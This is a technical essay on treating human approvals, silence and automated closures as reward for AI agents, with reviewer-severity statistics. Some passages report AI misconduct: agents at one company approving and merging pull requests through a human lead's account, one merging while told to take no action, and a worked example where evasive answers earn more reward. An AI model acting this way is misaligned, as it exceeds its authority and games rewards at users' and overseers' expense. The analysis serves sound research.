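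Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous. Then 0.9% of approved requests are dangerous, so the developer learns almost nothing about safety from an approval. A rejection is more informative, since 4.4% of rejected requests are dangerous, but about 95% of them would still be safe. With the 5% catch rate from long sessions and the same T, the two factors fall to 1.02 and 1.7.

With a reward of 1 for each approval, a safe command would earn 0.97 on average and a dangerous one 0.86. The difference favors the safe command, but it is small enough for another part of the reward to outweigh it. If a developer also rewards finished tasks, a risky shortcut that finishes more of them could earn a higher total reward.

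Developers need to know why a user rejected an action to make good use of the rejection. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. A user who rejects a command to delete a database may want the agent to make a copy first, or may not want the agent to touch the database at all. Users also sometimes reject actions for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another tool.

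How strongly an approval indicates that an action was part of the task also depends on what the agent is asking to do. All seven actions that Yan classed as overreach were outside the assigned task. Among the people who decided on every action, approval of these seven ranged from 20.6% for a public post about the user's travels to 88.2% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. If people approve necessary actions of both kinds 94.1% of the time, approval of a post multiplies the odds that it was part of the task by 4.6, while approval of a call multiplies them by only 1.07. Pooling the two would overstate the evidence from approval of a call, because people scrutinized only the post.

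Not every approved call was a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, and a traveller may be glad that the assistant checked the flight without being asked. An approval can therefore be good evidence that the user liked an action but poor evidence that they had authorised it. An agent trained on these approvals would learn to make extra calls and avoid extra posts. That suits a developer who wants to reward what users like, but not one who wants the agent to stay within its instructions.

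## Silence, timeouts and automatic closure counted as approval

Some logged approvals involve no decision about the output, not even the careless one a user makes by clicking "allow" without reading. When a timer closes a ticket or a program merges a change, the database stores the same success as it would after a careful review. Some systems count *non-objection*, the absence of a complaint or rejection, as approval.

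### Events that become approvals without a judgment

Several everyday arrangements work this way. A help desk may close tickets after a few days without a reply. A programmer can turn on auto-merge, so that the platform merges a pull request as soon as it meets the project's requirements, possibly hours later when nobody is watching. Some open-source projects use lazy consensus, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set period. A developer who rewards code that survives unedited, as Wang and colleagues proposed, gives the same credit to lines a programmer has checked and lines nobody has read.

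Customer support has unusually explicit rules for counting silence as approval, because some vendors bill by them. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI support agent, Fin, resolves. If the customer replies with something like "that helped", Intercom records a *confirmed resolution*. If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom records an *assumed resolution*, and 24 hours without a reply is enough. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists some less obvious cases.

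| What happens | What Intercom records |
|---|---|
| Fin answers and the customer writes "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution |
| Fin answers and the customer is silent for 24 hours | Assumed resolution |
| Fin answers and the customer leaves in frustration | Assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer is silent | No resolution |
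| The customer asks for a person, gets a request for more details and goes quiet | Resolution |
| Fin answers and an employee closes the conversation | Resolution, unless Fin had escalated it |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the resolution |

Intercom can count a conversation as resolved even when the customer asks for a person, which is a fairly clear sign that the answer was not enough. Employees can also hide a failure by fixing it quickly. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, an Intercom customer, bosbeest, describes staff who corrected a wrong answer from Fin before the person could complain, which produced an assumed resolution. This is one customer's account, but Intercom's reply to bosbeest in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* confirms that a colleague's message after Fin's answer doesn't by itself cancel the resolution.

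Cancelling a resolution when the customer comes back catches some failures. A post on Intercom's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), asks about customers who return through another channel. One forum user understood from Intercom that talking to an employee about another ticket within 24 hours also cancels the resolution, but the published rule mentions only the same conversation.

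Zendesk's rule for chat is stricter. It requires 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation that finds the response relevant, according to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. A relevant answer can still be wrong, though. Companies that use Fin choose when conversations close automatically, as Intercom's *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat* explains. They can also have Fin ask quiet customers whether they still need help, according to a support employee in *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*. Two companies with equally good answers could therefore report different numbers of confirmed resolutions.

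These rules are for billing, and developers don't have to use them for training. But Intercom does train on resolutions in some form. It announced custom models that would help Fin learn from "every successful resolution", starting with the choice of help articles. It did not specify whether assumed resolutions count. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the company has built reinforcement learning systems on real resolution outcomes.

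If assumed resolutions earned reward, silence after an answer would earn 1, while silence after a clarifying question would earn nothing. When the customer was likely to leave soon, a model would therefore earn more by guessing at an answer than by asking what the customer meant. Cursor's Composer learned the opposite habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits.

Even a confirmed resolution depends on a program classifying the customer's reply correctly. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes a customer who answered "Ok" when Fin asked whether they wanted to provide more details. The language model that classified replies labeled this as praise for the answer. Intercom relabeled 5,000 exchanges with a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet. By Claude's labels, about 14% of the replies that the first model had called positive were not, and the first model had missed about 23% of the negative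 ones. Either model could be wrong, but a complaint that the classifier misses can be counted as an assumed resolution if the customer writes nothing more.

### Silence as missing data

Suppose an AI agent answers 1,000 tickets. Of the customers, 200 confirm that the answer solved their problem, 100 dispute it, and 700 never reply, so a timer closes their tickets. The success rate depends on what the company assumes about those 700.

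| Assumption about the silent customers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent solved all their problems | 90% |
| They did as well as the customers who replied | 67% |
| The agent solved none of their problems | 20% |

If *s* is the share of silent customers whose problem the agent solved, the success rate is

0.20 + 0.70 · s

Without any assumption about *s*, the company knows only that the success rate is between 20% and 90%. In general, with C confirmed, D disputed and U silent cases out of N, the rate lies between C/N and (C + U)/N. The width of the range is U/N, the share of silent cases. A larger log doesn't narrow it, because 100,000 tickets in the same proportions would give the same 70-point range. The range also assumes that the 300 replies were interpreted correctly, so allowing for misread replies would widen it.

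The 67% figure is right only if silent customers are like those who replied. People often don't write back once their problem is solved, which would push *s* above 67%. Others give up on the chatbot and call instead, which would push *s* below 67%. A company that knows something about its customers can assume a range for *s* instead. If it has good reason to believe that *s* is between 40% and 80%, the success rate is between 48% and 76%.

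Counting silence as success turns the reward into the share of customers who don't complain. A model can raise that share by solving more problems, or by making complaints less likely. Suppose it can write either direct answers or long, evasive ones:

| | Direct answers | Evasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 70% | 60% |
| Unsolved cases in which the customer complains | 50% | 25% |
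| Solved cases in which the customer confirms | 30% | 30% |
| Average reward if silence counts as success | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Success rate among customers who reply | 58% | 64% |

The evasive answers earn more reward although they solve fewer problems, because people who receive them are less likely to object. Leaving out the silent tickets doesn't correct this, because it also leaves out the dissatisfied customers who never complained, so the evasive answers still earn more reward among customers who reply.

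### What a follow-up sample adds

The company can learn about the silent customers by contacting some of them. Suppose it picks 100 of the 700 silent tickets at random, all 100 customers respond, and 55 say the answer solved their problem. The estimate for *s* is then 55%, and the overall success rate is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 58.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%, a range of 13 points, compared with 70 points before the customers were contacted.

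Many of these people will ignore the follow-up too. If only 40 of the 100 respond, 22 of them favourably, *s* could be anywhere from 22% to 82%, because the other 60 people's answers are unknown. The overall success rate is then between about 35% and 77%, before allowing for sampling error. Contacting all 700 would give the same range if they responded at the same rate.

A small sample that the company pursues persistently is more informative than a survey sent to everyone and ignored by most. Suppose the company phones 50 customers until 45 have answered, and 25 of those report success. The success rate among the 50 is then between 50% and 60%, depending on the five who didn't answer. Using a small sample adds a standard error of about 7 points, but the total uncertainty is still much smaller than when 60 out of 100 people don't answer.

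Sometimes the company can find out what happened without asking the customer, by checking whether the parcel arrived or whether the customer phoned about it in the following week. These checks can also miss problems, since a customer may have bought the item elsewhere.

A developer comparing two models, or two styles of answer, needs a separate sample for each. In the example with evasive answers, the agent solved the problem for 77% of the silent customers who got a direct answer, but for only 58% of those who got an evasive one. Applying one sample's result to both styles would hide this difference.

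### When a program does the merging

Somebody may well have decided on a merge, but the log often doesn't show who. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests from five AI coding tools to see who started each one and which account merged it. An automated account did the merging in 54 cases, 0.24% of all merges. According to the recorded steps, a person had completed a review first in 33 of these cases, so the program only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review.

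A person may still have made the decision in those 21 cases, by enabling auto-merge, waiving the project's rules once, or setting up a system that merges whatever passes its tests. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper bound on the merges that automation authorised by itself.

The bound covers only recognisably automated accounts. Chung and Hassan identified them by GitHub's account type and by words such as "bot" or "copilot" in the account name, so an agent using a programmer's own login would count as human.

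At Bashi AI, 71 of the 263 merges under the approval rule rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead. Manji says nobody can establish who decided on these approvals, so a person may have decided on some of them.

Manji could trace what the agents did only because he had saved transcripts of their sessions. From 28 September, his account approved 86 pull requests from colleagues, and an agent submitted every approval. His account also made 317 merges in that period, of which agents issued the command for at least 262 and had turned on auto-merge for another 24. He had no transcripts from the other engineers' computers, so some of the remaining 192 merges under the approval rule may also have happened without a human decision.

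In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. No agent at the company had its own GitHub account, so a reward based on merges would have counted both merges as acceptance by a person.

The log can also omit part of a human decision. One engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fix.

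All of this comes from one small company, and Manji, who directed the agents, also chose which incidents to report. His account shows that an approval log can hide who made a decision, but he doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

### Closures that look like rejections

Silence can also count against an output. The autocomplete set-up that RLinf describes logs a rejection after ten seconds without a keypress. A developer who rewards merges gives a 0 to every pull request that closes unmerged, whatever the reason.

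Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 717 agentic pull requests by hand, with two people classifying each one. Of the 353 that closed without a merge:

- 126 (35.7%) had a visible technical fault, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work.
- 110 (31.2%) closed for reasons of workflow. For example, the change duplicated another one, a newer version had replaced it, or it had been inactive for too long.
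- 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason.

The method used to set bounds for silent customers also applies here. Faulty work explains at least 35.7% of the closures, and up to 68.8% if it also explains every closure without a visible reason. The sample left out pull requests that only bots had reviewed, so unexplained closures may be more common in an unfiltered log.

Workflow reasons accounted for 45.1% of the closures for Devin but 16.8% for Codex. Peralta and colleagues drew their sample from 9,799 pull requests. Applying the sample's percentages to that full set gives a rough idea of how much the treatment of closures affects a comparison. The table shows merges as a share of merges plus the closures that count as failures.

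| Closures that count as failures | Devin | Codex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All closures | 53.6% | 71.0% | 17.4 points |
| All except workflow closures | 67.8% | 74.7% | 6.9 points |
| Only closures with a visible technical fault | 82.7% | 83.7% | 1.0 point |

Most of Codex's lead therefore comes from closures that may have nothing to do with the quality of the code. Counting only visible faults probably makes both agents look better than they are, because maintainers sometimes close poor work without comment, and weak pull requests may be more likely to go stale. The percentages are also based on only 153 closures for Devin and 113 for Codex.

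Merges came with little explanation too. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no feedback that led to a revision and no reviewer corrections. The code may have needed no changes, or nobody may have looked closely.

### A coding scheme

A developer can keep these cases apart by storing a code for each event instead of a single field for success.

| Code | When to use it | Examples | Training label |
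|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | A person accepted this version of the output | A customer confirms the solution; a reviewer approves the final version | 1 |
| Explicit rejection | A person turned the output down because of a fault | A customer disputes the answer; a reviewer reports that the code fails | 0 |
| Silence | Nobody expressed a judgment of the output | Assumed resolution; lazy consensus; unedited suggestion; closure with no stated reason | None |
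| Automated action | A program or agent acted, and the log doesn't link the action to a person's decision | A timer closes a ticket; a bot merges without a review; an agent approves through a person's account | None |

One case can need several codes. When a timer closes a ticket, for example, the customer's lack of response is coded as silence and the closure as an automated action. When a bot merges a change that a person has reviewed, the label comes from the review, not the merge. If a person approved the final version and then enabled auto-merge, the label comes from that approval. If an agent enabled auto-merge and nobody reviewed the change, there is no label.

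Closures need a field for the reason, with at least the values "fault", "workflow" and "unknown". Only "fault" justifies a 0. A conditional approval should not count as a 1 until someone meets the condition. Manji recommends that reviewers put conditions in a request for changes, because GitHub counts an approval in full regardless of its text.

The scheme works only if the log shows whether a person or an agent took each action. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and recording which session submitted each action and who decided on it. He warns that a record of who decided is not independent evidence if the agent can write it. Bashi AI had not yet tried separate accounts when he wrote.

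Using "none" as a label removes 700 of the 1,000 tickets in the example from the labelled data. A follow-up can recover some of them. If a silent customer later confirms that the answer worked, the developer should add an explicit approval with its own date and keep the original code for silence, so that the log still shows which labels came from follow-ups.

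## Estimating how strict each reviewer is

A developer has to measure leniency before correcting for it. A reviewer's approval rate depends on the work they are given as well as their leniency, so it can be misleading. Suppose Ruth and Omar review code from two agents, X and Y. Omar is stricter than Ruth with both agents, but most of the code he reviews comes from X, whose work is better. His approval rate could therefore be higher than hers.

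| | Approval of X's changes | Approval of Y's changes | Share of X in the queue | Raw approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| Omar | 75% | 25% | 80% | 65% |

Omar is stricter than Ruth, even though his raw approval rate is 7 points higher. A developer who relied on the raw rates would give extra weight to Ruth's approvals instead of Omar's.

### A constant for each reviewer

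Logistic regression, which works with odds, can separate the reviewer from the queue. Ruth's odds of approving a change from X are 9 to 1, and Omar's are 3 to 1. For Y, their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 3. Omar's odds are a third of Ruth's in both cases, so a single number can describe how much stricter he is. Taking logarithms turns that factor into a difference:

log( Pₛⱼ / (1 − Pₛⱼ) ) = θₛ − ρⱼ

Here Pₛⱼ is the probability that reviewer *j* approves an output from source *s*. A source can be an agent, a model version or something narrower, such as one agent's database work. θₛ measures how readily reviewers approve that source's outputs, and ρⱼ is the reviewer's severity, the opposite of the leniency λⱼ in the earlier model. Statisticians call ρⱼ a reviewer fixed effect because the regression estimates a separate constant for each reviewer.

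Adding the same amount to every θ and every ρ changes none of the predictions, so the developer has to fix a zero point, usually by setting the average severity to zero. Ruth's severity is then −0.55 and Omar's is 0.55, a difference of 1.10, which is the natural logarithm of 3.

Severity is therefore measured only relative to the other reviewers in the log. If every reviewer started approving work without checking it, the average severity would still be zero, and the regression would attribute the extra approvals to the agents. Likewise, θ measures whatever wins these reviewers' approval, which may be a clear description rather than working code.

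### The many-facet Rasch model

The regression treats all of an agent's outputs alike. Educational testing has a family of models that can give each output its own quality score. The simplest is the Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, describe as predicting a correct answer from the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model adds other influences, or facets, such as the examiner's severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people who rate AI outputs on a scale:

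log( Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ ) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

- **Pₙᵢⱼₖ** is the probability that reviewer *j* gives output *n* the rating *k* on criterion *i*. The denominator is the probability of the rating one step lower.
- **θₙ** is the quality of output *n*.
- **δᵢ** is the difficulty of criterion *i*. A high score for accuracy may be harder to earn than one for readability.
- **ρⱼ** is the severity of reviewer *j*.
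- **τⱼₖ** is the extra difficulty of the step from rating *k* − 1 to rating *k* for reviewer *j*. It allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

An approval log usually has one criterion and two ratings, "reject" and "approve". The δ and τ terms then merge with the others, leaving θₙ − ρⱼ.

This version makes it possible to compare two reviewers without knowing how good any output is. Suppose Ruth and Omar each review the same 1,000 changes from X without seeing the other's decision. On average, 225 changes get only Ruth's approval and 75 get only Omar's. For 1,000 changes from Y, the numbers are 375 and 125. The ratio is 3 to 1 both times, because θₙ cancels:

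P(only Ruth approves) / P(only Omar approves) = exp(ρ_Omar − ρ_Ruth)

Changes on which two reviewers agree provide no information about the difference in their strictness. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses "invariance" to mean that the comparison of raters does not depend on which objects they rated. When data don't fit the model, researchers in the Rasch tradition look for a problem in the questions or the raters rather than adding terms until the fit improves.

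Most approval logs have only one decision per output, because users answer their own permission prompts and one colleague usually merges a pull request. Nobody can separate the output's quality from the reviewer's strictness using a single yes or no. The developer then has to compare reviewers who judged work from the same source, and assume that each reviewer got a typical sample of that work.

### Why reviewers need work in common

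Suppose Ruth now reviews only X's changes and Omar only Y's. The log shows approval rates of 90% and 25%, which are 3.30 apart in log-odds. All the developer can conclude is that

(θ_X − θ_Y) + (ρ_Omar − ρ_Ruth) = 3.30

The true difference in quality is 2.20 and the true difference in severity is 1.10, but 3.30 and 0 would fit the log equally well, as would 0 and 3.30. Even a million more reviews of the same kind would not show which pair is correct.

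Economists have the same difficulty when they try to separate what a worker's skill adds to wages from what the employer adds. Cheng, Ho and Schorfheide (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility*, study the standard equation, which in simplified form is

y = αᵢ + βⱼ + u

where *y* is the wage of worker *i* at firm *j*, α is the worker's contribution, β is the firm's and *u* is chance. If no worker has moved between two firms, and no chain of moves through other firms links them, the data cannot identify the difference between the firms. The same equation describes students and teachers, with test scores in place of wages.

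In an approval log, reviewers take the place of firms and sources that of workers. A developer can check for links by drawing a line between each reviewer and every source that person has judged. Severities are comparable only within a connected set, where a path of lines joins every reviewer to every other. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per output but warn that multiple ratings alone aren't enough, because a group of raters might rate only outputs that nobody outside the group rates.

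Even a connected set can give imprecise estimates if few decisions link its parts. Suppose Ruth has reviewed 1,000 changes from X and Omar 1,000 from Y, and the only link is Lin, who is as lenient as Ruth and has reviewed ten changes from each. The estimate of how much better X is than Y then depends on Lin's twenty decisions, and its standard error is about 1.2 in log-odds. That error carries over to the estimated difference in leniency between Ruth and Omar, whose true difference is only 1.10. Lin would have to review about 200 changes from each agent to reduce the error to 0.3.

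Such thin links are common in practice. According to Cheng and colleagues, *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) found that teachers in different schools were weakly connected. At Bashi AI, where the lead's account reviewed the engineers' changes and the engineers' accounts reviewed the lead's, at most seven changes could link the lead's severity to an engineer's. As a precaution, *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) analyses a set of firms that stay connected when any one worker is removed. Ruth and Omar would fail a similar test, since removing Lin separates them.

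Weak links also make a group of reviewers appear to differ more than they do, because chance errors spread the estimates out. If true severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Economists call this distortion limited mobility bias. *Gender Differences in Comparative Advantage Matches* (2024) points out that the bias appears in calculations of how much the estimates vary, not directly in the individual estimates.

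The errors are also linked. If the regression overestimates an agent's quality, it must also overestimate how strict that agent's reviewers are in order to match their approval rates. Good agents then seem to get strict reviewers, which can hide a real tendency for good work to go to lenient ones. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, found that this bias was severe in wage data from the United States and several European countries. After they corrected for it, differences between firms explained less of the inequality in earnings, and the association between high-earning workers and high-paying firms became positive in every country studied and was usually strong.

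### How an adjustment can remove real differences in quality

One shortcut is to subtract each reviewer's average approval rate from their decisions. Suppose agents X and Y submit the same number of changes, Ruth reviews 80% of X's and 20% of Y's, and Omar reviews the rest. Ruth's average approval rate is 82% and Omar's is 35%.

| | Raw approval | Average after subtracting the reviewer's rate | Approval if each reviewer saw half of each agent's work |
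|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 87% | +14.4 points | 82.5% |
| Agent Y | 30% | −14.4 points | 37.5% |
| Gap | 57 points | 28.8 points | 45 points |

The raw gap is too large because X's work mostly goes to Ruth, the lenient reviewer. The adjusted gap is too small because Ruth's average reflects both her leniency and the quality of X's work, and subtracting it removes both. Estimating θ and ρ together avoids this, since the regression compares X with Y within each reviewer's own decisions.

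The joint regression also fails if reviewers get different work under the same source label. In the earlier example, where a team lead forwarded suspicious outputs to an expert, the regression would estimate the expert's odds of approval at about a quarter of the generalist's. It would attribute the whole difference to severity, although both reviewers applied the same standards.

Narrower labels, such as "agent X, payment code, large change", make the work within each label more alike. They also reduce overlap, because fewer reviewers share each label. A developer with a small log may have to choose between labels that are too broad to compare reviewers fairly and labels that cover only one reviewer's work.

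### Small samples and shrinkage

A reviewer who has approved ten outputs out of ten has a raw approval rate of 100%, but would probably reject something eventually. Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of all reviewers:

p̂ⱼ = p̄ + Bⱼ · (yⱼ − p̄), where Bⱼ = v / ( v + p̄(1 − p̄)/nⱼ )

Here yⱼ is reviewer j's observed approval rate, nⱼ is their number of reviews, p̄ is the average approval rate and *v* is the variance of true approval rates between reviewers. Bⱼ is the weight on the reviewer's own record and rises towards 1 as their reviews accumulate.

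If the average approval rate is 60% and the variance between reviewers is 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 points), chance adds a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024 to a reviewer's approval rate over ten reviews. The reviewer's own rate then gets a weight of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.024) = 0.455, and the estimate for someone who approved all ten is 0.60 + 0.455 × (1.00 − 0.60) = 78%.

| Reviews, all approvals | Weight on the reviewer's own record | Estimated approval rate |
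|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 200 | 0.94 | 98% |

With these figures, shrinkage has the same effect as adding 12 imaginary reviews, 60% of them approvals, to each reviewer's record. The formula is an approximation. A fuller calculation, which assumes that true approval rates follow a beta distribution, gives 79% after ten reviews and, like the formula, 98% after 200.

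The chance variance has to be calculated from the average rate, as above. For a reviewer who approved all ten items, using their own rate would give 1 × 0 / 10 = 0, which wrongly implies that ten approvals leave no uncertainty about their true rate. The between-reviewer variance also comes from the log. If every reviewer has 20 reviews, chance contributes about 0.24/20 = 0.012 to the variance in their approval rates, so an observed variance of 0.032 leaves 0.02 for real differences between reviewers.

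Shrunken approval rates still mix severity with the difficulty of the queue, so shrinking θ and ρ within the regression is better. Cheng and colleagues describe this as trading some bias for lower variance, which helps most when links are weak. A new reviewer who really does approve everything gets too low an estimate at first, but across all reviewers the estimates are closer to the truth on average. The choice of method can matter a great deal for individuals. When Cheng and colleagues estimated the contributions of teachers in North Carolina, the teachers' ranking depended on the estimator.

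Shrinkage can also conceal missing overlap. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) notes that a mixed-effects model, which shrinks both sets of constants, can use the whole network even if it isn't connected. If Ruth reviews only X and Omar only Y, a model that assumes agents and reviewers vary equally still divides the 3.30 into 1.65 for quality and 1.65 for severity. That even split comes entirely from the assumption, and the true values are 2.20 and 1.10.

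Ordinary logistic fixed effects can't give a finite severity estimate for a reviewer who always or never approves. The regression picks the severity that makes the observed decisions most probable. For a reviewer who approved all ten items, the probability of that record is 28% if the log-odds of approval are 2, 83% if they are 4 and 98% if they are 6. The probability keeps rising as severity falls, so the best-fitting severity is minus infinity. Some programs report an extreme estimate with an enormous standard error, while others drop the reviewer. Dropping such reviewers, as Yu, Jia and colleagues did with 57 reviewers, removes the people most likely to be rubber-stamping from a study of leniency.

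Assuming that severities follow a normal distribution solves the problem, because it makes extreme severities improbable from the start. A variance of 0.02 in approval rates near 60% corresponds to a variance of about 0.35 in log-odds. With that variance, the most probable severity after ten approvals is about −0.8, which implies an approval rate of 77%.

A less visible error occurs when the model fits a separate quality constant for every output but each output has only two reviews. When Ruth approves an output and Omar rejects it, ordinary fitting places the output's quality halfway between their thresholds, so it exceeds Ruth's threshold by only half the difference between them. To match the 3-to-1 ratio of disagreements, the estimated difference has to double, from 1.10 to 2.20. Having both reviewers judge more of the same outputs doesn't correct this, but calculating the difference directly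 from the ratio of disagreements does.

### Discrimination, type of work and drift

The basic Rasch model assumes that all reviewers are equally good at telling good work from bad. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, object that two examiners with the same pass rate get the same severity, even if only one of them passes the better students. A more general model multiplies quality by a number for each reviewer:

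log( Pₙⱼ / (1 − Pₙⱼ) ) = aⱼθₙ − ρⱼ

The multiplier aⱼ has the same role as in the earlier model of a reviewer's decision. To estimate it, a developer needs each reviewer to have judged outputs of clearly different quality, and needs other evidence of that quality, such as several colleagues' reviews of the same outputs. With only one review per output and no other evidence of quality, the developer can't tell which approvals were deserved.

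Severity affects what we can learn from a reviewer's decisions even when aⱼ is the same for everyone. In Wang, Wu and Qiu's work, a reviewer's sensitivity to a small difference in quality is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for outputs the reviewer approves half the time and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, for outputs the reviewer approves 95% of the time. Lenient reviewers are therefore most useful for separating poor work from mediocre work, and strict reviewers for separating good work from excellent work.

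A reviewer's severity can also vary with the type of work, as with the practitioners who would readily accept a low-risk cleanup but not a security change. The developer can estimate a separate severity for each reviewer on each type. This treats Ruth on web pages and Ruth on database code as two different reviewers, so the overlap requirement applies within each type. With 400 reviewers and five types, the developer has to estimate 2,000 severities, most of them from a handful of decisions. Shrinking each estimate towards the same reviewer's average keeps those based on few decisions from taking extreme values.

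Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, also let a rater be harsher with one subject than with another. Their raters can score the same subject on several criteria, which helps to separate a rater's bias towards that subject from a chance low score on one criterion. This help isn't available when a reviewer gives only a single yes or no.

To track drift, the regression must include a severity for each reviewer in each period, and some of the work must be comparable across periods. The developer could slip old outputs back into the queue, for instance. Without such work, the regression can still show that Omar has relaxed more than Ruth, but if everyone has relaxed equally, the change will look like an improvement in the agents.

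Mignemi and colleagues also model changes within a sitting. One term lets a rating depend on the quality of the previous item, since a mediocre item may look worse after an excellent one. A flexible curve lets a rater's discrimination rise or fall over the sequence as they learn or tire. Both require an accurate record of the order in which each rater saw the items. Their main example, a study of how people perceive smells, includes this record.

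All these extensions depend on the number of reviewers as well as the number of reviews. Mignemi and colleagues warn that it is difficult to learn how raters in general are distributed from a panel of about five. A small company would likewise have little evidence for estimating the variance *v* in the shrinkage formula, and its choice of *v* would largely determine the result.

### Applications to AI evaluation

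Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. Agreement between raters was poor to moderate. Three raters tended to be lenient and three severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

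T5, a model trained on example summaries, ranked highest among the AI models by raw average. After adjustment with the Rasch model, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrank some models because lenient or harsh raters happened to score them.

The study's design makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so most of a rater's leniency should have applied equally to all the sources. The new ranking may come more from how the researchers fitted the model. They could not fit one model to all the sources together, so they fitted each source separately. Scores from separate fits are comparable only if something is assumed to be equal across them, such as the raters' average severity. The researchers also had no independent measure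 of quality to show which ranking was right, and they call the work a proof of concept.

Sachdeva and Boudol linked raters more reliably. They had nine language models rate the hatefulness of 70 social media comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the comments' scores at the values from the human ratings, so they only had to estimate the models' severities and use of the rating scale. Severity here means reluctance to call a comment hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median human. A company could use a few dozen outputs that many reviewers have judged as a similar reference for approvals.

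One constant per model was still not enough to describe severity. Of 90 combinations of model and survey question, 30 showed a severity clearly different from that model's average. In a larger set of comments, the same was true of 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models clearly stricter, lowering the odds of choosing a more hateful answer by factors of 1.3 to 1.8, even though language models don't get tired or bored. The study covers hate speech and a single rating of each comment, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to approvals of code.

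Correcting for severity also leaves a good deal of error. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by eight people. After allowing for each person's severity, the typical gap between actual and predicted ratings was still about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They then did the same for ratings by 17 language models. Human and language-model estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the sizes of their remaining errors across summaries had a correlation of only 0.15. A severity constant can correct a reviewer's average rating without identifying which outputs the reviewer misjudged.

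### Whether severity is a stable trait

Giving each reviewer a severity constant makes sense only if that person's strictness stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reasons to doubt that it does. One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which no severity constant can represent.

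They also analysed how 97 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on themes such as privacy and self-harm. They measured inconsistency as the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, divided by the variance expected among randomly chosen ratings by the same person. They divided the differences in this measure into three parts: 0.008 for the person, 0.036 for the theme and 0.026 for everything else. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of these differences. They conclude that inconsistency is "not a stable individual trait that can be predicted ex ante".

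Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. Differences between people account for only 11% of the total variance, but each person was measured on about 23 themes, and averaging over themes removes most of the remaining noise. By the shrinkage formula, a person's result on one theme should get a weight of 0.008/(0.008 + 0.026), or about 0.24. Their average over 23 themes should get about 0.88, which is high enough to tell people apart fairly reliably. Because background and personality don't predict inconsistency, a developer can't screen for it before seeing any ratings, but the differences between people may still be stable.

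Inconsistency also differs from severity, since a person can be reliably lenient. The measure may even penalise good judgment, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy 10 and a plan for stalking 90 will look inconsistent. Differences between themes could partly reflect how varied their prompts are.

In these data, inconsistent people also tended to be lenient. People with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent people would therefore remove many of the lenient ones and make the remaining ratings stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would produce a better reward model.

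The difference between 0.24 and 0.88 is a reason for developers to be careful about applying a severity estimate to one narrow type of approval, for example when calibrating a reward model to each rater. If severity behaves like inconsistency, an estimate from a reviewer's whole record can describe their average severity well but predict poorly how strictly they review database migrations. A developer could test this directly by estimating each reviewer's severity twice, on separate sets of shared outputs of the same type, and checking whether the two estimates agree.

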